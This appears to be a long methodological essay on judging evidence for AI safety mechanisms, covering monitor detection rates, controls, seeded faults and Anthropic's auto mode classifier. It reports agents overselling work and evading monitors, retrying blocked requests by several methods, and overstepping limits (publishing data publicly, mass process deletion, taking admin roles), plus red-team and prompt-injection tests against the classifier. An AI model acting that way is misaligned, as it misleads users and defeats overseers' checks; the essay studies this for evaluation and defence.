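The monitor flagged all 40 incidents that employees reported, so capture–recapture estimates 280 × 40/40 = 280 incidents in total and a detection rate of 100%, but the real rate is 28%. If employees had noticed subtle incidents as often as obvious ones, they would have reported another 160 subtle incidents, and the monitor would have flagged about 16 of those. It would then have flagged about 56 of the 200 reported incidents, or 28%, which is the correct rate.

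The number of reports also matters. If employees had reported only five incidents, a monitor that detects 55% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of flagging all five, so a perfect score would rule out only detection rates below about 55%. With 50 reports, it would rule out rates below about 94%. Both figures apply only to the kind of incident that employees notice.

OpenAI's comparison is still good evidence that the monitor catches what staff notice and report. If the monitor had missed several incidents that ordinary users spotted, that would have been a clear sign of weakness, but OpenAI says it found no such misses.

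### Zero incidents

The monitor's zero alerts at the highest severity can also support an upper bound on the rate of such alerts. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the probability of seeing no events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after zero events in *n* trials, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

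With no highest-severity alerts in ten million trajectories, the rate of such alerts is probably below three in ten million. The limit on actual events is looser because the monitor may miss some. If it detects half of the most severe events, the limit is six in ten million, and if it detects a tenth of them, the limit is thirty in ten million. A record with no alerts doesn't show what share of these events the monitor detects.

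By the same rule, if the invented vendor had read 500 unflagged outputs and found no faults, the share of faulty outputs among all the unflagged ones could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%. That would mean about 58 misses and a detection rate of about 80%, so a clean sample of that size wouldn't justify a claim of 95% detection.

The rule is meaningful only if *n* counts real opportunities for the event to occur, or *exposure*. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) reports a clean record, but some of the exposure was missing. In the system it describes, an AI agent repeatedly uses a program as a customer would, notes what breaks, writes a repair and adds it to the main code after other AI models have reviewed it. Over seven weeks, the system made more than 1,094 such changes to two financial software products. Roy reports no production downtime, security incidents or data loss, and attributes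 this to "structural properties, not luck".

Roy is right about the cause. The agent worked on isolated copies of the code, with no direct access to the live service and no access to production keys, customers' wallets or user data, so it had no opportunity to leak a production key. With no opportunities, *n* is zero and 3/*n* sets no limit on the leak rate. The record is a good argument for isolating an agent, but it provides no evidence that the tests and reviewing models would prevent losses if a company let the agent handle real money. Roy acknowledges that the system had never run with real transactions on a live blockchain.

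The paper also claims zero regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. Each of the 1,094 changes could have been a regression, so a count of zero puts the rate below about 0.3% per change by the rule of three. Roy limits the claim to regressions that the automated tests detect, and others may exist.

The same paper suggests that some regressions got past the tests. Roy says that people most often had to intervene because AI models sometimes silently undid earlier work when combining conflicting edits. A person then had to notice the change and reverse it. Most readers would count that as a regression, so the 0.3% limit applies only to regressions that the tests can detect.

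Roy describes one product's demonstration tests as blind for about twenty iterations, from 53 to 74, because an access key was missing. The paper separately presents as a success a run of 16 iterations, from 55 to 70, in which the agent found no new bugs while using that product. The agent's trial use and the demonstration tests are different steps, so the overlap may be a coincidence. But a test that can't run properly can't detect a regression, so the iterations with the missing key shouldn't count towards *n* for the demonstration tests.

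In a simpler example from the paper, an agent built a new service that passed all 38 of its tests but failed every job it accepted. None of the tests had started the service and sent it a request, so none could have revealed this fault. The 38 passes therefore don't support the failure rate below 8% that zero failures in 38 trials might otherwise suggest.

### A measured base rate

To fill these gaps, someone has to examine a whole body of live work, including the parts that raised no alarm. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the AI research organisation Transluce, does this for 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from the work of Transluce's own staff.

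The study looked for two kinds of misbehaviour. *Overselling* means leading the user to believe work is more complete or better tested than the record supports, for example by claiming that tests passed when the agent never ran them. *Monitor evasion* means weakening or skipping a check on the agent's work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use.

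An AI model, Claude Opus 5, judged every transcript against detailed written instructions. The researchers developed these instructions by running drafts on 100 randomly chosen sessions, reading cases the judge had called severe, and comparing its verdicts with a small set of human labels. They then had a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it, and they reviewed the disagreements themselves.

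| | Sessions judged | All cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling, SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Overselling, Transluce staff | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, SWE-chat | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Monitor evasion, Transluce staff | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Unlike the 14,000, these figures have a denominator, and they vary widely with the definition of a flaw. A company could truthfully report that agents oversold their work in more than a third of SWE-chat sessions, or that they severely oversold it in fewer than one in 50.

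The judge's own errors could distort the rates. The share of sessions that a judge flags is *db* + *f*(1 − *b*), the denominator of the precision formula, so anyone who knows the judge's error rates can solve for the true base rate. Suppose the judge detects 90% of severe monitor evasion and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. A flagged share of 1.9% would correspond to a true rate of about 1%. If the judge instead detected half of the severe cases and raised no false alarms, the same flagged share would correspond to a true rate of 3.8%.

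Transluce doesn't publish error rates for its judge. Among 3,671 sessions by Transluce's own staff, the judge found at most one severe case of monitor evasion, since two would have rounded to 0.1%. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of sessions would have flagged about 37 of them. So false alarms probably don't explain much of the 1.9% in SWE-chat, unless those sessions are much harder to judge.

Misses are more likely than false alarms. The researchers worked mainly to prevent false alarms among severe cases, and told the judge to treat a case as not severe when the evidence was unclear. The extra model rechecked only severe verdicts, so it could lower the severe rate but never raise it. This is verification bias again, and it makes both the judge and the agents look better, because severe cases that the judge missed don't count against either. Transluce also says that lies of omission were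 hard to spot. I think the severe rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

The large gap between the two datasets is the most useful result for readers of vendor reports. If the measured rates of severe monitor evasion are right, a monitor that detects 90% of it and wrongly flags 1% of other sessions would be correct in about 64% of its flags on SWE-chat, but in 2% or less on Transluce's own sessions. Precision measured on one group of users could therefore badly mislead another group.

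Even within SWE-chat, severe cases of monitor evasion were unevenly distributed. One user accounted for 41 of them, almost half, possibly because that user had given the agents explicit rules about review that they could break. Without those 41 cases, the rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%. The denominator also includes many sessions with no required check for an agent to skip. The rate among sessions with a check must therefore be higher than 1.9%, but Transluce doesn't report it.

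### Incidents without a denominator

By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had collected 44 incidents in which AI agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. It scores each for how far the agent overstepped its task and how deceptively it acted. METR took 18 from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies supplied two anonymously. The 18 are those METR found most interesting from a larger set that included more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating.

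Nobody can turn the 44 into a rate, because there is no count of the tasks the agents performed. Comparisons between companies would also mislead, because a company that looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them will have more entries in the catalogue. One that publishes nothing will appear to have had no incidents. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often.

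METR also concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. That is reassuring about these incidents, but they could enter the catalogue only because somebody had already caught them. An incident that left no trace in the records would probably be missing. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

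## What comparison would show that the mechanism made the difference?

To show that a mechanism made a difference, a vendor has to run the same kind of work with and without it and judge both sets of results the same way. A list of flaws the mechanism caught can't replace that comparison, even if every catch is real, because something else might have stopped them.

The invented filter from earlier caught 240 faulty answers. Suppose that without it, users would have noticed 150 of the faults straight away and asked again, and the other 90 would have misled somebody. The filter then prevented 90 harmful answers but also blocked 60 sound ones. Suppose also that a simple list of banned phrases, which costs almost nothing to run, would have stopped 70 of the 90. For a vendor that already has the list, the filter prevents only 20 more harmful answers, even though the filter's log still shows 240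 catches.

The *counterfactual question* is what would have happened without the mechanism, or with a cheaper one. Nobody can observe the answer directly, because each reply either passes through the filter or doesn't, but a control gives an estimate of it. The mechanism can also change how people work. A programmer who knows that a reviewing agent will read every change may test less carefully, so some of the bugs the agent catches might not exist without it.

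### 474 tasks without a control

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system that its author, a researcher at the University of Southampton, designed and built. One agent, the Composer, writes a draft from source documents. A second, the Corroborator, checks the draft against the sources and sends it back if any claim lacks support. Drafts that pass go to the Critic, which can't open the sources and scores each draft from 0 to 100. If the score is below 85, the draft returns to the Composer with comments. The idea is that AI agents, like people in an organisation, might produce reliable work together even if none is reliable alone.

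Of the 474 projects, 69% were completed, but only 167 received any verdict from the Corroborator. The Corroborator classed 381 of 733 documents, or 52%, as fabricated. Quality scores rose by an average of 79% between the first draft and the last, over an average of 4.3 rounds, but the 79% comes from only 98 projects.

Waites did not run the same tasks with a single agent. One agent with the same sources, told to check its own draft and revise it four times, might have done as well for less money. Without that baseline, readers also can't tell whether 69% is a good completion rate for these tasks.

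No human labels confirm the Corroborator's 52% rejection rate. Waites argues that the nearly even split shows real discrimination because the Corroborator neither approves nor rejects everything, but random rejection could produce the same split. Suppose 52.5% of the documents contained an unsupported claim. A checker that detected 90% of those and wrongly rejected 10% of the others would reject 52% in total, as would one that rejected 52% of the documents at random.

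The "fabricated" verdict is also broader than it sounds, because a single unsupported claim is enough to receive it. Six projects in a row that described the system itself received this verdict. Waites considers those rejections correct even where the system had the capability described, because the documents supplied did not establish it. The 52% can therefore include true but poorly documented statements.

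The quality scores come from the Critic, which is part of the system, and the loop stops once the score reaches 85. That rule can produce a gain in scores even if the drafts never improve. Suppose the Composer produced the same draft every time, and the Critic randomly scored it 90 a quarter of the time and 60 otherwise. The loop would run until a 90 came up, which takes four rounds on average. The first score would average 67.5 and the last would always be 90, so the average gain would be 22.5 points, close to the reported gain of 24.9 points over 4.3 rounds.

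The real drafts changed, often in response to specific comments, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But the Composer may also have learned what the Critic rewards. An outside expert could test this by scoring the first and last drafts without knowing which was which.

The most striking result came when the Composer had to summarise the themes of a literature review from a source that was only a list of search results. It invented themes at first, but by the fourth round it refused and offered alternatives. The prompt that all the agents share calls for them to acknowledge uncertainty rather than fabricate, and the Composer's own prompt forbids fabrication, though Waites describes the refusal as behaviour that nobody instructed. A single agent with those prompts might have refused too.

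Waites acknowledges most of these limitations, including that there was no controlled experiment or panel of experts, that all the results come from one family of models under constant human supervision, and that the evidence is not definitive. The paper opens by disclosing that the system drafted the text under human direction. The system also analysed its own logs. Waites proposes comparing the system with a single agent, and with a version in which the Critic can open the sources but is instructed not to. The second comparison would show whether the separation has to be enforced or whether an instruction is enough.

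The records are public, so an outsider could check a sample of the 733 verdicts now. Checking them would not show what a single agent would have written, so someone has to run a single agent to find out.

### Controls in live use

In *shadow mode*, a mechanism records what it would have done but doesn't act. The vendor connects the filter to live traffic, logs its verdict on each answer and sends every answer to the user as before. Reviewers later read a sample of flagged and unflagged answers without seeing the verdicts. The vendor also traces what happened to the flagged answers, such as whether the user noticed the fault or another check stopped it. The vendor of the invented filter could learn this way that users would have caught 150 of the 240 faults themselves.

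Shadow mode can't show how people or agents respond when the mechanism blocks them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) describes an experiment with programming agents. In one run, a gate refused an agent's request to a forbidden part of a service. The agent kept trying and sent seven such requests in all, using four different methods. A gate in shadow mode would have let the first request through, and the rest of the run would have gone differently.

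Random assignment captures these responses. Before each session starts, software randomly chooses whether the mechanism will act in it. The vendor then counts harmful outcomes in both groups, including in sessions that crashed or that users abandoned. The people who judge the outcomes shouldn't know which group a session belongs to. They also can't rely on the mechanism's flags, because the group without the mechanism would then appear to have no harmful outcomes. If a block in one session changes what a user does in the next, the vendor should assign each user or company to one group instead of assigning sessions separately.

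The main difficulty is running enough sessions. Suppose a mechanism halves the share of harmful sessions from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the vendor needs about 47,000 sessions in each group. That is feasible for a popular chatbot, but not for a start-up with a few dozen customers.

A *staged rollout* suits a vendor that plans to give everyone the mechanism but can't do so at once. The vendor puts the teams in a random order, switches the mechanism on for a few at a time and compares them with those still waiting. Suppose faults fall from 20 to 12 per 1,000 changes in the first teams. Looking only at those teams before and after would suggest that the mechanism prevented 8. If faults in the waiting teams fell from 20 to 15 over the same weeks, perhaps because a better model arrived, the mechanism accounts for only 3.

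This comparison ends when the last team gets the mechanism, so it can miss slow effects. It is also weaker if the teams share code, because catching a bug in one team's work also protects teams that don't have the mechanism yet. And if the vendor starts with its most careful teams instead of choosing at random, the effects of their care will be wrongly attributed to the mechanism.

### Comparing with a cheaper safeguard

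In *LoopSkill*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared their safeguards for programming agents with a simpler alternative and with no safeguards. The LoopSkill control system lets a task advance only after verifying from the records that the report, review and code belong together. The researchers gave three versions of a programming agent the same 20 software bugs, with 30 minutes for each. A separate process then ran hidden tests on the finished code, so the safeguards did not influence the scoring.

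| Version | Correct repairs |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Agent with one reviewer | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| Agent with LoopSkill's full safeguards | 7 of 19 (37%) |

None of the 19 runs with full safeguards reached the final step, at which LoopSkill accepts a task as complete. A vendor without a control condition could have presented this as a success, claiming that its safeguards refused 19 unproven claims of completion. But seven of those runs contained a correct repair. Many rejections happened because the model had to supply identifiers and checksums in an exact form and got them wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a rejection may reflect an awkward interface rather than a useful safeguard.

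Comparing two versions on the same bug gives stronger evidence. Across the 19 bugs with valid results for both, the agent alone succeeded six times where the safeguarded agent failed, and the reverse never happened. If neither version were better, each of those six results would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of all six favoring the same version would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Against the agent with a reviewer, the count was four to none, which would happen by chance 12.5% of the time.

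Even the 3% is only suggestive, because the researchers cut the study from 140 planned runs to 60 after seeing early results and did not randomise their order. The study also measures the safeguards' overhead much better than their benefit. It doesn't report how often LoopSkill accepted something it should have rejected, or how many of the six bad repairs the agent made alone a user would have accepted as finished.

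Many vendors' tests don't include a version with one reviewer. A customer who can add a reviewer cheaply needs to know whether the full system does better than that version, and a comparison with an unprotected agent wouldn't show this.

*Phoenix* (Koech, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of six agents and seven safety mechanisms that repairs bugs in public software projects. The system resolved 18 of 24 test cases, or 75%. The test had no single-agent baseline, which the paper lists as a limitation, so the result doesn't show that six agents are better than one. The 70% from LoopSkill's plain agent can't serve as that baseline, because the two teams chose different cases from the same public collection, SWE-bench Lite, and ran them under different conditions.

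Koech and colleagues also tried Phoenix on 42 real bug reports and feature requests, and report that it "preserved correctness" in all of them, meaning that no previously passing test failed afterward. For the Java projects, they judged this by reading the code instead of running the tests. About half of the proposed changes did not fix the reported problem and typically added generic code in newly invented files. A program that changed nothing would also have scored 42 out of 42. This comparison is a quick check on any safety measure, because a measure that gives such a program a perfect score can't show that a system is useful. Koech and colleagues say that their measure shows the absence of new failures, not a successful repair.

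### When nothing goes wrong in the control

A control is of little use if the problem never occurs in it. Dhuri, an independent researcher, tested whether a one-page file of rules makes programming agents safer. Some runs had no file, some had the rules, and some had a neutral file of about the same length. Like a placebo in a drug trial, the neutral file separates the effect of the rules from the effect of having any extra text. Dhuri published the hypotheses and the analysis code before the main runs.

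Automated checkers flagged 11 possible bugs in the work done without a file and 6 in the work done with the rules, a difference that a vendor could have announced as a 45% reduction. Dhuri read every flagged line without knowing which group it came from and judged all of them to be false alarms. The agents had written no real bugs of the kinds the checkers look for, with or without the rules, so the comparison could not show whether the rules prevent such bugs. The verdict on this hypothesis was "inconclusive".

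Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without a file, 67.7% with the rules, and 100% with the neutral file used as a placebo. The content of the rules therefore caused the drop, not the presence of a file. Codex applied one of the rules to parts of the program where the task had not asked for it. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

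The experiment also tested whether agents would cross four forbidden boundaries, such as calling a route marked "do not use" or obeying an instruction planted in a document. These hypotheses received "no verdict" because each group had only 15 runs, below the minimum of 20 that Dhuri had set in advance. More seriously, a script error left the gate on at three of the four boundaries, both in the runs without a file and in those with the rules. The gate blocked every forbidden request, so no agent in either group could cross those boundaries, whatever effect the rules had.

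The same thing can happen in production without any error, because companies often use several safeguards at once. If a later filter stops whatever an earlier check lets through, the number of harmful answers will be the same with or without the earlier check. The vendor therefore needs to log attempts at each layer as well as final outcomes. The gate's log did record attempts, but only 3 in 45 runs without a file and 2 in 45 with the rules. All five were by one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model.

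### Inserting the fault on purpose

Seeded faults solve the problem of a control in which nothing goes wrong. The testers choose the kinds of fault, insert them into otherwise normal work without telling the people or agents meant to catch them, and confirm that each one took effect. They then count how many faults the mechanism catches and remove the rest before they do harm. Anthropic's paired study of auto mode, with 1,053 testers, used this design.

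A seeded test also needs runs without a seeded fault, because a mechanism that flags everything would catch every fault. If the two kinds of run are otherwise identical, a difference in the results must come from the fault. In live work, a run without a seeded fault may still contain a natural flaw, so someone has to check the work before counting an alarm as false.

*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this design on simulated robot arms. EAST is a method for testing robots, not a safeguard, but its design would also suit a test of a safeguard. The study inserted eight kinds of fault, such as a delayed command or a swapped instruction, in 200 runs each. It paired each of these 1,600 runs with a control run in which the intervention had no effect, and with an exact repeat of the faulty run. The robots broke a safety requirement in 699 of the faulty runs (44%). The method reported no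 false violations in the control runs, and every repeat matched the original result.

By the rule of three, no false alarms in 1,600 runs would put the false-alarm rate below about 0.2%. The real upper limit is higher because the runs were not fully independent, as they covered only 12 combinations of task and robot controller.

Tian and colleagues also checked whether each robot had actually encountered the danger that the fault was meant to create. In 370 runs it hadn't, and the robot failed its task without breaking a safety requirement. The robots behaved safely in only 43% of the 1,230 runs where the danger did arise. Counting the other 370 runs as safe raises the figure to 56% of all runs. A vendor testing a monitor could make the same mistake by counting faults that never reached the monitor.

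### Removing one component at a time

A vendor can find out what each part of an architecture contributes by removing it and repeating the test, which researchers call an *ablation*. Tian and colleagues ran 480 candidate tests through their full method and through seven versions that each lacked one component. The full method turned 81% of the candidates into valid tests. Without its validity check, the share fell to 61%. Without the component that discards duplicates, the share rose to 85%. That measure alone would have made the component look harmful, but without it the tests revealed fewer distinct kinds of failure.

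Removing one part at a time can also mislead if two parts do the same job. If two filters each catch the same 200 flaws, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both lets all 200 through. Testing every combination avoids this, but each added mechanism doubles the number of versions to test. Phoenix's seven safety mechanisms would need 128 versions, compared with eight for the full system and seven single removals. The single removals would still be informative, because one of the seven mechanisms only renews an access token before it expires, which keeps the system running but may not make it safer.

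### Is it wrong to withhold a safeguard?

Some engineers object that a control leaves users unprotected for the sake of an experiment, and they are right if the vendor already has good evidence that the mechanism prevents serious harm. In that case, the vendor should switch it on for everyone. Before a test, though, the vendor usually doesn't have that evidence, and the mechanism may do damage of its own, as the full safeguards in LoopSkill seem to have done.

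Shadow mode removes most of the difficulty of running a comparison without putting users at risk. The vendor keeps every existing protection and adds the new mechanism, which only records, so users are no worse off than before. To see how agents respond to being blocked, the vendor can use an isolated copy of the system. Dhuri's agents worked against a mock service with made-up passwords, so a successful attack would have harmed nobody.

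Shadow mode works least well for the most dangerous actions. Suppose the mechanism flags a command that would delete a customer's database. An employee who sees the alert in time should stop the command, but then the vendor never learns whether something else would have stopped it. If nobody reads the log until the next day, the vendor will have recorded a deletion that it could have prevented. The vendor can let the mechanism act on the most severe cases and keep the rest in shadow mode, but then it has no live comparison for the severe ones and must rely on seeded faults.

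### Are seeded faults realistic?

Taking seeded faults from real incidents is a good answer to the usual objection that an engineer who invents them will choose ones that are easy to think of and probably easy to catch. Tian and colleagues collected 107 descriptions of robot failures from 15 published papers. After two experts reviewed how the researchers had sorted the descriptions and linked them to the eight kinds of fault, 81 remained as direct support. A software company can use faults from its own history. GenBrain AI, for instance, could restore the old order of message and record in a copy of its platform and see whether its reviewing agents notice.

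Faults from past incidents have two weaknesses that nobody has fully solved. They include only failures that somebody noticed, as do the incidents in METR's catalogue. An agent may also have seen the incident before. Zhao and colleagues had to exclude one run because the platform's memory had exposed the agent to an earlier solution. Changing the details of a fault reduces that risk but makes the fault less like the original.

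Even if each fault is realistic, the mix of faults also affects the failure rate. The 44% failure rate in EAST depends on running each kind of fault 200 times. One kind, in which a robot arm lets go of a block before the other arm is ready, caused a violation every time. Without it, the rate would be 36%. To predict the failure rate in live use, a vendor has to weight each kind of fault by how often it happens there, which the vendor often doesn't know.

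## What can a detailed vendor study establish? The case of Claude Code's auto mode

A detailed vendor study can establish how many dangerous actions in a known set a mechanism caught, and whether it caught more than some alternative did, but not how many it will catch for users whose agents go wrong in other ways. Anthropic's evidence on auto mode illustrates both points because it is unusually detailed and outside researchers who tested the same product got a very different result.

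Auto mode's classifier approves Claude Code's actions so that the user doesn't have to. The agent can read files without this check. It can also edit files inside the project without it, because the user can review those edits through version control. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which is a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. A fast first stage passes or flags each action, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged ones before allowing or blocking them. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

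### Nine misses out of 52

Anthropic published the first error rates for auto mode in March 2026. Among 10,000 actions by agents working for its own employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. Among 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions, it let through 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that second rate runs from about 9% to 30%.

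The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, so the set excluded any dangerous action that everybody overlooked. OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employees' reports had the same weakness. If the actions that people overlook are also harder for the classifier to catch, its miss rate on all dangerous actions is higher than 17%.

Anthropic also used these 52 cases to design the classifier. It tuned the first stage on them, and it withheld the agent's explanations partly because including them had made the results on these cases worse. A design chosen this way will usually do a little worse on new cases. The selection and the tuning both make the 17% figure more likely to be too low than too high.

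Anthropic could have emphasised the classifier's 5.7% miss rate on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders, but it calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It also reports that the first stage alone would have missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut false blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions but increased misses. A vendor can therefore lower its miss rate by blocking more, so a miss rate means little without the false-positive rate for the same version.

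Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks can be false alarms. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a million actions would include 1,000 dangerous ones, of which the classifier would block 830. It would also block about 4,000 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 17% of the blocked actions would be dangerous, a figure that matches the miss rate by coincidence. Users could tolerate this, since the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a false block.

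Low precision does undermine claims based on the number of blocks, such as Anthropic's claim about Gusto, the customer with a block in about 10% of its sessions. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. False alarms alone could therefore explain Gusto's figure if about that many actions per session go to the classifier. Nobody can check this without the number of actions per session. The 0.4% is itself uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 actions include those that skip the classifier. If half of them did, the rate among the rest would be 0.8%.

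The March account is most useful in explaining why the classifier missed dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It concluded that auto mode is a substantial improvement on having no checks but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

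### The experiment with 1,053 testers

By August, Anthropic was claiming more, namely that auto mode is at least as safe as the way people normally approve actions. Its best evidence is an experiment with seeded faults. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers and gave them programming work in an environment built for the study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not on what. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode then faced the same commands:

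| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%. They made the same decision in 247 cases, so those cases can't favour either. Auto mode was right in 800 of the other 806. If the two were equally good, each would have been right in about 403, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

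Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic, but that rate doesn't show how often they catch dangerous commands, because most of the prompts may be harmless. The experiment also tested this by planting dangerous commands, and the testers approved 86% of them. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Using both checks would have helped very little. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers refused six, so the combination would have stopped 943 instead of 937. People might do better if the software asked them only about a few doubtful actions, but the experiment didn't test that.

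People are probably more careful with their own files than the testers, who had no project of their own to lose. But even if owners were four times as careful, they would stop about 54% of the commands, still far below 89%. Usual practice among Claude Code's users may also be worse than the experiment suggests, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

The experiment compared auto mode with people approving commands out of habit, and nobody told the testers to study each command. It therefore doesn't show whether auto mode would be safer for a bank that has two engineers read every command before it runs on a live database. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

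Anthropic doesn't report false alarms on the testers' ordinary prompts, which is a larger gap in the evidence. The March figure suggests that false blocks are rare, but it comes from an earlier version and different actions.

The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to judge than real ones. They were clearly dangerous, and they replaced whatever the agent had been about to do, so the user had probably said nothing that resembled consent. In March, the classifier had failed most often on questions of consent. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it gave the same 20 commands to about 50 testers each, the 89% would depend mainly on 20 decisions by the classifier.

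Willison accepts the main conclusion, that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. That seems right. The experiment is strong evidence that the classifier beats inattentive approval on obvious dangers, but it did not test careful review or less obvious dangers.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

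Anthropic also compared the two modes in live use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had consented to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and also for how explicitly the user had requested it. A severity of 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

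Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, and the flags may work differently in the two modes. A blocked command might itself make a session look suspicious, for instance. Auto mode would then add many harmless sessions to the flagged group, which would lower the harmful share without preventing any harm. In the invented figures below, the two modes are equally dangerous and every harmful session attracts a flag:

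| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,600 | 4,200 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The error could also go the other way. If the systems had flagged only 800 auto mode sessions, 2.4% of them would be about 19 harmful sessions, and auto mode would be about five times as safe as manual approval. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of flagged and total sessions in each mode.

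Without those counts, readers also can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance. Chance would be a poor explanation for 63 out of 1,000 against 24 out of 1,000, but 3 out of 48 against 1 out of 41 would be almost no evidence of a real difference. Anthropic adds that the gap held at every severity level it tested, but a session at level 9 also counts towards "7 or above", so these results aren't separate confirmations.

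Users also chose their own mode. In March, Anthropic had advised against replacing careful review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, where a mistake is more likely to reach a live database. That would make manual approval look worse even if it were just as good at stopping harm. But auto mode users may have given their agents longer tasks with more chances to go wrong, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. Comparing similar tasks in the two modes would remove some of this bias, and assigning the mode at random would remove nearly all of it.

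The grading model may make the classifier's typical mistake, which is to accept something the user said as consent when it isn't. If so, it will record the resulting harm as requested and leave it out of the 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how often the grading model agreed with people. The comparison therefore supports auto mode only weakly, much less than the experiment does, even though it comes from real work.

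Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
- An agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control.

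These are specific enough to be useful to an engineer, who can check whether an agent elsewhere could obtain such a role. Like GenBrain AI's four bugs, they are weak evidence of the detection rate because there is no count of similar actions that got through. The first also closely resembles an example in the March account, in which an agent tried to share a script through a public site, so the classifier's designers already knew about this kind of case. Anthropic doesn't say whether other controls would have stopped the mass deletion.

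### Two commissioned tests

Anthropic states that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. The two tests it commissioned are evidence about how well auto mode resists attacks, but they can't support that comparison because the published results don't include people approving the same actions.

Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. It gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had got past the classifier. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo retested it on held-out attacks, which Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the held-out attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across shared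 and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The held-out result is more informative because a developer can improve on known attacks without improving on new ones. Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for it, but readers can estimate one. Suppose the old version missed 120 of 1,000 held-out attacks, the same 12%. The new version would catch 60 of those and miss about 18 of the other 880, for a total of 78 misses, or roughly 8%. So most of the improvement seems to carry over to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. Anthropic doesn't say whether false blocks also became more common.

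Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates, so Anthropic is the only source for the fall from 12% to 7%. The paper describes the methods in general terms and lists questions that developers of monitors need to answer. One is what it means for a user to authorise an action, and most of the misses in March involved the same question.

The second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios against three Claude models in auto mode, ten times per model, and none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded.

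Ten attempts at the same scenario aren't independent. If a model recognises a trap the first time, it will probably recognise it the other nine times, so the repeats add little information about other traps. If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the success rate below about 0.4%, by the rule of three. In the extreme case where all ten attempts at a scenario always end the same way, the test contains only 72 independent observations, and the limit is about 4%.

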